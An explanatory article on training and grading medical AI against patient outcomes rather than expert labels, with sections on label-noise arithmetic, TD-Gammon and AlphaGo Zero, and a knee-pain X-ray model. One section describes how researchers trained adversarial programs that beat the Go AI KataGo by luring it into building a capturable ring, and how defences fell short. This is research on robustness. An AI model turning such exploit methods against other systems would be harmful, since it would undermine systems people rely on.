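# Training and grading AI on patient outcomes instead of expert judgment

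## Expert labels, outcome labels and why agreement with experts sets a ceiling

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine learns from expert opinion. Developers collect X-rays, photographs of the retina or electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), have trained people label what each one shows, and fit a model to those labels. They then grade the model by how often it agrees with experts on new cases. A smaller line of research instead uses what later happened to the patient, or what the patient felt, as the correct answer. Researchers have built such models for knee pain, death, cancer and sudden cardiac death. Some predict the outcome better than experts' own readings of the same image do, but a score for agreement with experts can hardly ever show this.

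### Labels and reference standards

A label is the answer that goes with a case in a dataset. An expert label is a trained person's judgment, such as a radiologist's grade, that developers use as the correct answer. An outcome label is a record of what happened to the patient, such as death within a year, or what the patient reported, such as a pain score.

During training, the model guesses what an image shows. An algorithm compares the guess with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next guess on a similar image is closer to the label. After many thousands of adjustments, the guesses follow the labels. No step checks whether the label is correct for the patient, so if a radiologist overlooked a tumour, the algorithm adjusts the model toward overlooking similar tumours. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis from MRI scans, describes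 the usual arrangement, in which an expert radiologist labels the scans and the model potentially learns to repeat that radiologist's opinion every time.

A model can memorise its training cases, so developers test it on held-out data, meaning cases kept out of training. The answers treated as correct for those cases are called the reference standard. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a reporting guideline, recommends this term over "ground truth" because medical labels may themselves be uncertain.

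*Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists several sources of labels, including tissue under the microscope, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan, and outcomes such as the time until a tumour returns. Tissue labels still involve expert judgment, because a pathologist has to read the sample, but they add information from outside the image. A model and a dentist using the same X-ray can both miss a lesion that it does not show, and grading one against the other will never reveal the mistake.

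AI is often graded against human judgment. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, audited 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the model saw, and one more did not disclose its reference. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 789 evaluations of language models that concerned treatment and found that 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion.

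### The arithmetic of the ceiling

If an expert labels 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right, a perfect model will disagree with the expert on the other 20. Grading against the expert's labels counts those 20 as the model's mistakes, so the perfect model scores 80%. A model that copies the expert scores 100%, even though it is wrong about 20 patients.

Agreement also underrates models between these extremes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases and its errors are independent of the expert's. The two agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the model scores 74%. It looks mediocre even though it is more accurate than the expert. A model can score above 80% only by sharing some of the expert's mistakes.

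The effect is greatest for good models, because they make few real errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image-recognition benchmarks, reports that 42% to 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabeled.

In medicine, the gap between agreement with experts and truth can be very large. In a study of human cadavers that compared dental X-rays with tissue sections, readers of a single digital X-ray caught 27% of the lesions that the tissue confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary use this study to consider a model with a sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) of 0.90 and a 2% false-alarm rate, both measured against such readers. If the model's chance of flagging a lesion depends only on whether the readers marked it, the model catches 0.90 × 0.27 of the real lesions, plus 0.02 × 0.73 by accident among those the readers missed,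 for a total of about 0.26. They present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a real model might detect more of the lesions the readers missed. Errors that are independent of the experts' errors make a model look worse than it is, as in the 74% example, while shared errors can make it look better. Data on agreement alone can't show which is happening.

Results from HealthBench, a test of language models on health questions, show how little we can learn about accuracy from agreement data. Two clinicians and the language model GPT-4.1 each judged whether 5,105 answers were free of factual errors, and all three gave the same verdict on 66.2% of them. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the same agreement data would fit an accuracy of 66.2% for GPT-4.1 if it was wrong on every remaining answer, or 100% if it was right on every one.

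### Random and systematic error

The ceiling described so far applies to grading. Experts' mistakes do less harm in training, up to a point that depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) deliberately corrupted the training labels in a standard set of handwritten digits with known answers. The network misread 1.01% of test digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were switched to a random wrong digit, and only 8.23% when 80% were switched. It could still learn the right answers because the wrong labels were spread across nine digits. At 80% corruption, an image of a 3 is still labeled "3" one time in five, while each wrong digit appears about one time in eleven, so the correct label remains the most common across thousands of images. These error rates were measured against the true labels, and the network would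 have scored far worse against the corrupted ones.

In one study of retinal photographs, two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise, which averaging can remove. If three readers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, their majority vote is right on 89.6%. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A model trained on many readers' labels can benefit in the same way and become more accurate than any one of them.

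Averaging readers' judgments cannot correct an error they all make. Suppose all readers misjudge the same 10% of cases and err independently on the rest, and each is right on 80% overall. A majority vote of three would be right on about 87%, and adding more readers could never raise that above 90%. In dental X-ray simulations that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible below 1 mm at the incisors and 3 mm at the molars, so a larger panel would still miss them. High agreement can therefore be a bad sign, and *Beyond Agreement* (2025), a review of labelling in educational AI, warns that it can mask low-quality judgments when annotators share a bias.

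Recent theory on models that learn from weaker teachers makes the same distinction. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, a student model can filter out its teacher's random variation, but whatever the teacher's structure leaves out limits how well the student can perform. *Trust Functions* (2026) attributes part of the remaining gap to systematic mistakes that students inherit from their teachers, unless the data happen to allow correction.

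Having several readers per case can partly overcome the ceiling on grading. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive two limits from agreement alone. The average annotator's accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the mean agreement over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The model's accuracy cannot fall below its agreement with the annotators' majority vote. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. The three independent readers above agree pairwise 68% of the time, so their upper limit is 88.7%. A perfect model agrees with their majority on 89.6% of cases, which is just above that limit. On a real test of whether one sentence follows from another, with five annotators per item, the best model reached 91.9%, compared with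 an upper limit of 90.4% for the annotators.

The formula assumes that where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that copies the majority breaks this assumption because it never gives the right answer in those cases. The formula would put that copy's accuracy at 100%, when the true figure is 89.6%. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a small set of true labels where possible, as a check.

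### Four combinations of training and grading

Since developers choose the training labels and the reference standard separately, there are four designs.

| Training labels | Grading labels | Meaning of a high score | Can it reveal skill above the experts'? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | The model reproduces expert judgment | No, except under assumptions like those of Xu and colleagues |
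| Outcome | Expert | Learning from outcomes led the model to the experts' answers | No, with the same exception; anything it found beyond them counts as error |
| Expert | Outcome | Expert judgment, with some noise averaged out, predicts the outcome | Yes, within the limits of the experts' shared errors |
| Outcome | Outcome | The model predicts the outcome | Yes, including from signs no expert has described |

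The labels used for grading determine whether a model's advantage over experts can be detected, and the labels used for training limit how large that advantage can be. A model trained on expert labels can still beat the experts when graded on outcomes. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that a model fitted to experts' own predictions outperformed those experts on new cases. But such a model cannot easily recover a sign the experts ignore. Alkhattab and Bokhary mention work in which measurements of image texture distinguished healthy bone from dental lesions that readers could not see. A model trained to reproduce the readers' labels learns to ignore that signal.

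A "yes" in the last column also requires scoring the experts against the same outcome on the same patients, as the knee-pain study did with radiologists' grades. A high score for the model alone doesn't show how well experts would do. *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?* (Lee, 2020) noted that researchers had rarely made this comparison.

### Three senses of exceeding experts

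"Better than experts" can mean that a model predicts an outcome better than the experts' assessments do. This sense is the easiest to establish and to oversell, because the experts may not have been trying to predict that outcome. For example, a cardiologist reading an ECG for rhythm disturbances is not estimating the patient's chance of dying within the year.

It can also mean that the model does the experts' own task better, which takes a reference standard more trustworthy than the experts. Here a model can easily fall short. In one study in the dental audit, a commercial program found 47.9% of the diseased teeth that a three-dimensional scan revealed, and clinicians found 65.3%. In a much smaller evaluation against readers of the same X-rays, the same product family had scored 92.3%. (The two evaluations differed in patients and design as well, so the reference standard need not explain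 the whole gap.)

Or it can mean that patients do better when someone acts on the model's output, which neither of the other achievements guarantees. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of colonoscopy. Software that finds the most polyps will also find some that grow too slowly to cause harm in the patient's lifetime, and removing them carries risks. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, puts the question of what decision a tool changes ahead of every question about its accuracy.

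### Measures of prediction

Studies that grade by outcomes mostly report one of three numbers.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 for death within a year, then in 80 of 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gives the higher risk to the patient who died. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model that reports half of every patient's true risk has the same AUC as one that reports the true risk, but its percentages would badly mislead a doctor who relied on them.

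A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another at any given moment. If people whom a model classifies as high-risk have a hazard ratio for death of 2, those still alive on any given day are dying at twice the rate of those still alive in the comparison group. If deaths are rare in the comparison group, a ratio of 2 may still mean very few deaths in the high-risk group.

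R², the share of variance explained, applies to outcomes on a scale, such as pain from 0 to 100. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average for everybody. If the model's squared error is 90% of that baseline, R² is 0.10, so the model accounts for a tenth of the variation in pain between patients.

### Why outcome labels are scarcer

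An expert can label an image in minutes, but outcomes can take years. In the two of the 44 dental studies that used treatment outcomes, those outcomes came three and nine years after the X-ray. Following patients for that long costs money, and researchers lose contact with some of them. A hospital's files also may not show what happened to patients elsewhere, so researchers have to link images to death or cancer registries, each of which requires its own permissions.

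In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that this scarcity of usable data holds medical AI back more than money or doctors' habits do. Nightingale Open Science is a platform that tries to address the problem by offering researchers de-identified medical images with outcome-based labels. Kaul and Khurshid want far more training on outcomes, but they concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for it because the same entry can mean different things in different hospitals, even though American law requires common formats for electronic records. A patient's outcome also depends partly on the doctors who treated them.

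## Backgammon and Go programs trained on game results

Board games avoid most of the problems with using patient outcomes. A game ends quickly with a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of them. Researchers could therefore make early comparisons between training on expert moves and training on game results. Gerald Tesauro, a computer scientist at IBM, built a backgammon program using each method.

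### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track. A player can hit a lone checker and send it back to the start, so many decisions trade safety against a better position. Computers of the time could not look far ahead, because each turn has several hundred possible combinations of dice rolls and legal moves. A program therefore needed an evaluation, a number that estimates how good a position is, and it chose the move that led to the position with the best evaluation.

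Tesauro (1989), in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, reported that Neurogammon, a backgammon program whose neural networks were trained on expert data, had won all five of its matches at a tournament in London, the first tournament victory for any program that learned. The networks received the position of every checker and hand-designed features that encoded concepts experts use.

Tesauro trained the second program, TD-Gammon, without expert moves. A network with random initial settings chose the moves for both sides, and an algorithm adjusted it according to which side won. The first games were so aimless that they often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit opposing checkers and protect its own (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*).

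The early versions of the self-taught network received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, the best of them played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from expert moves and expert features. Tesauro then gave the self-taught network the same features, and it played far better than Neurogammon and every other earlier program. The second comparison is fairer, but it does not show whether game results were better labels than expert moves or only more plentiful, since a computer can generate results indefinitely and expert games are limited.

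TD-Gammon also came close to the best human players. Its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three of them, while typical commercial programs lost more than a point per game against players at that level. A later version, which had trained longer and searched a little way ahead, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. A few dozen games is a small sample in a dice game, but analysts who reviewed the program's moves also rated it near or above the top humans.

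### Temporal-difference learning

A game has dozens of moves but only one result, so a learning algorithm has to work out which positions contributed to the win or loss. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing each prediction with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning in one position and 70% in the next. The algorithm treats the first estimate as too low and raises it slightly. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by smaller amounts.

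After each move, the rule for changing the network is:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here w is the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and Δw is the change to them. Yₜ is the estimate for the position at move t, so the first bracket is the difference between two successive estimates. The learning rate α is a small constant that keeps each change modest. The gradient ∇Yₜ is the direction of change in the weights that raises Yₜ fastest. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If λ is 0.5, the position one move back gets half the correction and the one before it gets a quarter.

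At the end of the game, the actual result z takes the place of Yₜ₊₁. If the last estimate for White was 0.9 and White won, then z is 1 and the difference is 0.1. (TD-Gammon had four outputs, for a normal or a double-value win by either side, and Tesauro applied the rule to each.)

Only this last correction uses the result of the game. In the first games, the other corrections compare one random guess with another. But the network soon becomes accurate about positions just before the end, and its estimates for those positions then serve as targets for the positions before them. Over many games, its estimates become accurate for positions closer and closer to the opening.

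When λ = 1, the rule gives every position the final result as its label, as ordinary outcome training does, if we ignore the small changes to the weights during the game. The corrections for the first position are (Y₂ − Y₁), (Y₃ − Y₂) and so on up to the final result z, and they add up to z − Y₁ because the intermediate estimates cancel. With a lower λ, the network's own later estimates partly replace the final result.

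TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. It could still choose well because the positions it compared in any one turn were very similar, so its errors on them were nearly the same. AUC also depends only on ranking, so a model can score well on it with inaccurate estimates.

### Play-outs that changed expert opening play

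Backgammon analysts judge a move by its results using a method called a rollout. For each candidate move, a computer plays out the rest of the game thousands of times with different dice rolls, and analysts choose the move with the best average result.

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 with a move called slotting, which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position if the opponent doesn't hit it. In 1992, Robertie published play-outs by TD-Gammon in which a more cautious move, splitting the two rearmost checkers, did better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

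Another case came from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made an obvious-looking move, which three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later chose a different move, and that move scored nearly a tenth of a point better in the program's play-outs. If the program had been graded on agreement with experts, its choice would have counted as an error.

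Because TD-Gammon played both sides of these play-outs, a flaw in its play could have distorted the averages. Tesauro acknowledged the concern but reported that even weaker programs had given reliable play-outs for most positions. The change in opening play has better support than the judgment on Sylvester's move, because the split also succeeded in games between humans. In chess, researchers have since taught grandmasters concepts taken from a self-taught program.

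### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The versions before AlphaGo Zero started by learning from thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its training and compares it with training on human moves.

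AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p for every possible move, along with a value v that estimates whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (1). Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, concentrating on moves with a high p or that have led to good positions so far. The search then gives each move a new probability π, which is higher the more often the simulations tried that move. Better moves usually rank higher under π than under p.

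When the game is over, each position gets a label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then reduces this quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. When v is 0.6, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the player won and (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if the player lost.

The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. It multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds the products together and reverses the sign. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the network gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. The penalty falls to its minimum, 0.50, when the network also gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

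In the third term, θ is the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. A small constant c, which Silver and colleagues set to 0.0001, discourages large weights and so makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

Only the first term uses the game result directly. But the search that produces π depends on v, so results also affect which moves the network learns to prefer.

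For the comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games that people had played on KGS, an online Go server. They kept the terms of the loss but set π, the target for moves, to 1 for the move the human played and 0 for all others. This made the move target an expert label, although a table in the paper describes the KGS games as amateur. The network still learned a little from who won, because they kept the first term at a hundredth of its usual weight.

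They then tested the networks on professional games. The human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a self-play network of the same size after three days of training. A larger self-play network trained for 40 days reached 51.3%. At playing Go, the order was reversed: the self-play program defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Judged by agreement with experts, anyone would have picked the weaker player. (Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but in their table it has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177 and 0.180.)

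The paper plots the difference in strength between these two programs but doesn't give a number. The closest comparison with a numerical result is between the larger version of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Master used the same network design and also trained by self-play, but it started from a network trained on human games. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed features, so its human starting point may not account for the whole gap.

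AlphaGo Zero's better-known result, a 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, is weaker evidence about labels because the network's design had also changed. In a separate test with the same training games, improving the design alone added about 1,200 rating points.

### Elo ratings

Those rating points are on the Elo scale, which converts game results into one number per player. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score for A is:

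E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858, a gap of 327 points. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.87, or 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 AlphaGo Zero won in their match. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10. That would make a gap of 200 points worth 62%, whereas they give 75% elsewhere, and base 10 yields 76%.)

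A program's rating depends on which opponents it is rated against. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when calculating its ratings, because ratings based only on games among its own versions would have been unrealistically high.

### Why a game result is a clean outcome label

A game result is a clean label because the rules define it, every game produces one quickly, and a computer can play any number of games.

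The aim in backgammon and Go is to win, so the result of a game measures success directly. AlphaGo Zero trained under a formal version of Go's rules that lets a computer score any final board. Traditional rules do not settle the score if play stops while territory is still open.

The program took about 0.4 seconds per move and completed 4.9 million games in three days, whereas patients' outcomes can take years.

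No game is lost to follow-up, and nobody chooses which games will have a result. AlphaGo Zero did resign games that looked lost, to save computing time, so in those games its own estimate decided the label. To check those estimates, Silver and colleagues had it play 10% of games to the end regardless, and adjusted the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won.

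Play-outs are possible because a program can return to the same position and try two moves thousands of times each. A doctor cannot return a patient to the same condition to compare two treatments. Tesauro recognized this limit in 1995, noting that someone who applied his method to financial trading might have only a fixed amount of historical data. Most questions people ask language models also fail to meet at least one of the four conditions.

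### What a result leaves out

A game's result reflects a player's overall play rather than the quality of any single move. A player can blunder and still win because the opponent blunders later, and AlphaGo Zero's training still labels the position after the first blunder as a win for that player. Such errors mostly average out over millions of games, but a few dozen games provide little evidence about any one decision.

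A win also shows only that the moves were good enough to beat that opponent. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) draws on earlier work by Zhou and Riis, who argued that programs of this type can become champions without becoming experts at games where the best move depends on a pattern across the whole position that self-play rarely reveals.

A program's win rate is an average over the opponents it has played, just as a medical model's AUC is an average over the patients in the test. Tesauro warned that without dice to vary the positions, a program playing itself might reach only a narrow range of them and develop "some horrible strategy" that still worked against itself.

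### Weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo played at a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

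Yet amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. By the Elo formula, a 97.3% score puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, even though it is a poor player. A single rating for each player can't represent these results, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

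People can also use the weakness. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without this method, the best humans need extra stones to compete with KataGo. In July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone advantage, though most observers had expected him to lose, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

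Programs for other games may have similar gaps. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. This result comes from one training run per program.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing the ring pattern. Later versions hardly ever lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of them won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

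They also tried nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one at the same search depth. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a shallower search depth and 4% at a deeper one. The defences made attacks harder but did not rule them out. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against any fixed opponent, so a test against known adversaries can make a program look much safer than it is.

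The cause of the weakness is still unclear. One possible cause was the convolutional network, a common design that processes the board in small patches before combining them, and so might fail to recognize a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program that used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary still won 78% of games against it, and the researchers named self-play as a likely remaining cause.

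Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates the two designs. The known attack succeeded against it 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a convolutional network, though they tested it on 24 existing games and not against a newly trained adversary. They had trained both networks on human games, so self-play cannot fully explain the weakness either. Perhaps large rings are too rare in both human and self-play games for a network to learn how to judge them.

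## Knee pain predicted from X-rays

Pain is harder to measure consistently than the result of a game, because only the patient can report it and two patients may use the same scale differently. It is also what doctors try to relieve when they treat an arthritic knee. In January 2021, Emma Pierson, David Cutler, Jure Leskovec, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer described in *Nature Medicine* a model they had trained to predict patients' own pain scores from knee X-rays. The model predicted pain better than radiologists' grades did, and its predictions accounted for much more of the difference in pain between Black patients and others.

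### Unequal pain at the same grade

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint and changes the bone around it. Doctors judge its severity from an X-ray, but the X-ray is a poor guide to how much the knee hurts. Some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot.

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare patients with the same X-ray grade. One explanation is that causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, make the same damage hurt more, in which case psychosocial support might help. The other is that Black patients have more damage of a kind that the grade misses, in which case physiotherapy, drugs or surgery might help. Earlier research had mostly pointed to causes outside the knee, but that conclusion relied on the grade capturing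 the damage that causes pain.

### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

*Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957) introduced the five-step scale that radiologists still use. Grade 0 means no sign of osteoarthritis. Grade 2 means definite bony spurs, and grade 4 means large spurs, a severely narrowed gap between the bones and deformed bone ends. The World Health Organization adopted the scale as its standard in 1961, according to *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*. Some insurers require the grade before they approve a knee replacement.

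Pierson and colleagues suggest that the grade may miss causes of pain in people of color because it was developed in white British populations. In an interview for Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?* (2021), Obermeyer traced the grade to studies of coal miners in Lancashire. *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) describes a less direct link to miners. Kellgren had studied rheumatism in miners in north-west England, but he and Lawrence tested their scale on 510 X-rays of various joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64, chosen at random from an urban population. The paper does not give their race, but nearly everyone in Britain at the time was white.

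The scale also has faults unrelated to race. Kellgren and Lawrence never specified which features belong to which grade, and a later review found five different descriptions of the scale in use. A knee that has lost cartilage without growing bone spurs does not fit the scale, and arthritis behind the kneecap does not count towards the grade. In studies since 1957, agreement between readers has ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Another study, of 632 patients, found only 0.38 for the ordinary front view.

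### Training on pain scores

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had X-rays of both knees and answered questions about each knee, such as how much pain they felt when straightening it fully. Their answers gave a pain score from 0 to 100 on the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), where a lower score means more pain.

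Pierson and colleagues used data from five visits over four years by 4,172 participants with sufficiently complete records. They counted each knee at each visit as one observation. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and development, and held out 11,320 observations from the other 1,295. They did not analyze the held-out data until they had settled the training procedure.

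The model was a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers, which had already been through training on everyday photographs. Its only input was the X-ray of both knees, flipped where necessary so that the knee in question was always on the same side. Training reduced this loss:

loss = (Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the pain score the patient reported, and Ŷ is the network's prediction. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists scored on the X-ray, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, spurs and cysts. The constant λ sets the weight of these features.

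Expert labels therefore still helped in training. The second term pushed the network to recognise features that radiologists consider medically relevant, while the first rewarded it for anything in the image that went with pain. The researchers chose among versions of the model only by their error in predicting pain. (Some of the expert labels were assumptions. Radiologists had scored most of the 18 features only in people who developed visible osteoarthritis in at least one knee, so the researchers entered zeros for everyone else.)

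To check their method, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. It reached an R² of 0.87, which is close agreement with the experts, but even a network that matched the grade perfectly could predict pain only as well as the grade does.

### Prediction for individuals and for groups

On the held-out patients, the pain model had an R² of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the radiologists' grade. Both are low. The standard deviation of the pain scores, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 16.2 points. The typical error is about 15.4 points when predicting pain from the grade and about 14.8 with the model, so the model is little help in telling how much a particular patient's knee hurts.

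A model can still account for much of a difference between groups, because variation between individuals averages out over many patients. Black patients made up 16% of the held-out group, and their pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. By these figures, race accounts for only about 6% of the variance in pain (0.16 × 0.84 × 10.6² / 16.2²), so a model with a low R² could in principle account for all the racial gap.

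To measure how much of the gap each severity score accounted for, the researchers fitted a regression:

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and b is the gap between patients with the same severity score. Without a severity score, the gap is 10.6 points. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduces it to 9.7, and adjusting for the model's score reduces it to 6.1. The researchers repeated the calculation for income and education.

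| Groups compared | Unadjusted gap | Gap after adjusting for the radiologists' grade | Gap after adjusting for the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without a college degree and with one | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The percentages come from unrounded gaps. The 95% confidence interval for the 43% is 33% to 56%. The three rows are not independent, because more than 60% of the Black patients were also in the lower-income group, and a similar share were in the group without degrees.

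### What "explained" means in this regression

In a regression like this, the gap shrinks by c times the difference between the two groups' average severity scores. Adding the model's score shrank the racial gap by 4.5 points, and the researchers estimated c at 0.94 with no other adjustments and 0.83 after adjusting for race, income and education. The model must therefore have predicted pain about 5 points worse, on average, for Black patients. "Explained" here means that Black patients' X-rays had more of whatever the model associates with pain, whether or not that feature causes the pain. The remaining 57% of the gap could come from outside the knee or from damage that the model cannot detect on an X-ray.

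Leskovec went further, telling Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee" and arguing that AI could not have detected it if it were anywhere else. In Tradeoffs' *This Algorithm Can Help Docs Better ID Pain in Black Patients* (2021), the Harvard physician Bapu Jena was more cautious, writing that stress and other outside factors may still matter but may have received too much attention. Leskovec's argument holds only if knee damage is the only link between an X-ray and pain. X-rays also contain clues to a person's weight and to where the picture was taken, and later researchers could even predict beer drinking and bean eating from this cohort's knee X-rays.

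Race is the most troublesome of these possible clues. Black patients report more pain, so a network that could infer race from an X-ray would reduce its error by predicting more pain for them. Its score would then appear to explain part of the gap just by encoding race. Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within each group. These checks rule out a model that detects only race, but the model could still detect damage and also add a few points for race, in which case its score would overstate how much of the gap comes from damage.

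Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, and also trained five networks on equally large sets that included them. The score from the network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap by about 20%, which was 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for the other five. A network trained without Black patients could hardly learn to associate signs of being Black with pain, so the 20% reduction probably reflects something else, though signs of low income could have contributed.

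The researchers attribute the rest of the improvement to diversity, arguing that the network needs examples from Black patients to learn what their pain looks like. But those examples would also let it learn to associate race with pain, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Self-reported pain as an outcome

Pain is an experience, so the patient's report is the most direct measure of it. A doctor's estimate would be another expert label, and Pierson and colleagues cite evidence that observers' racial and class biases affect how they judge other people's pain. The patient's report reflects everything that influences pain, from cartilage to mood, but a model given only an X-ray can learn only the part that has some trace in the image.

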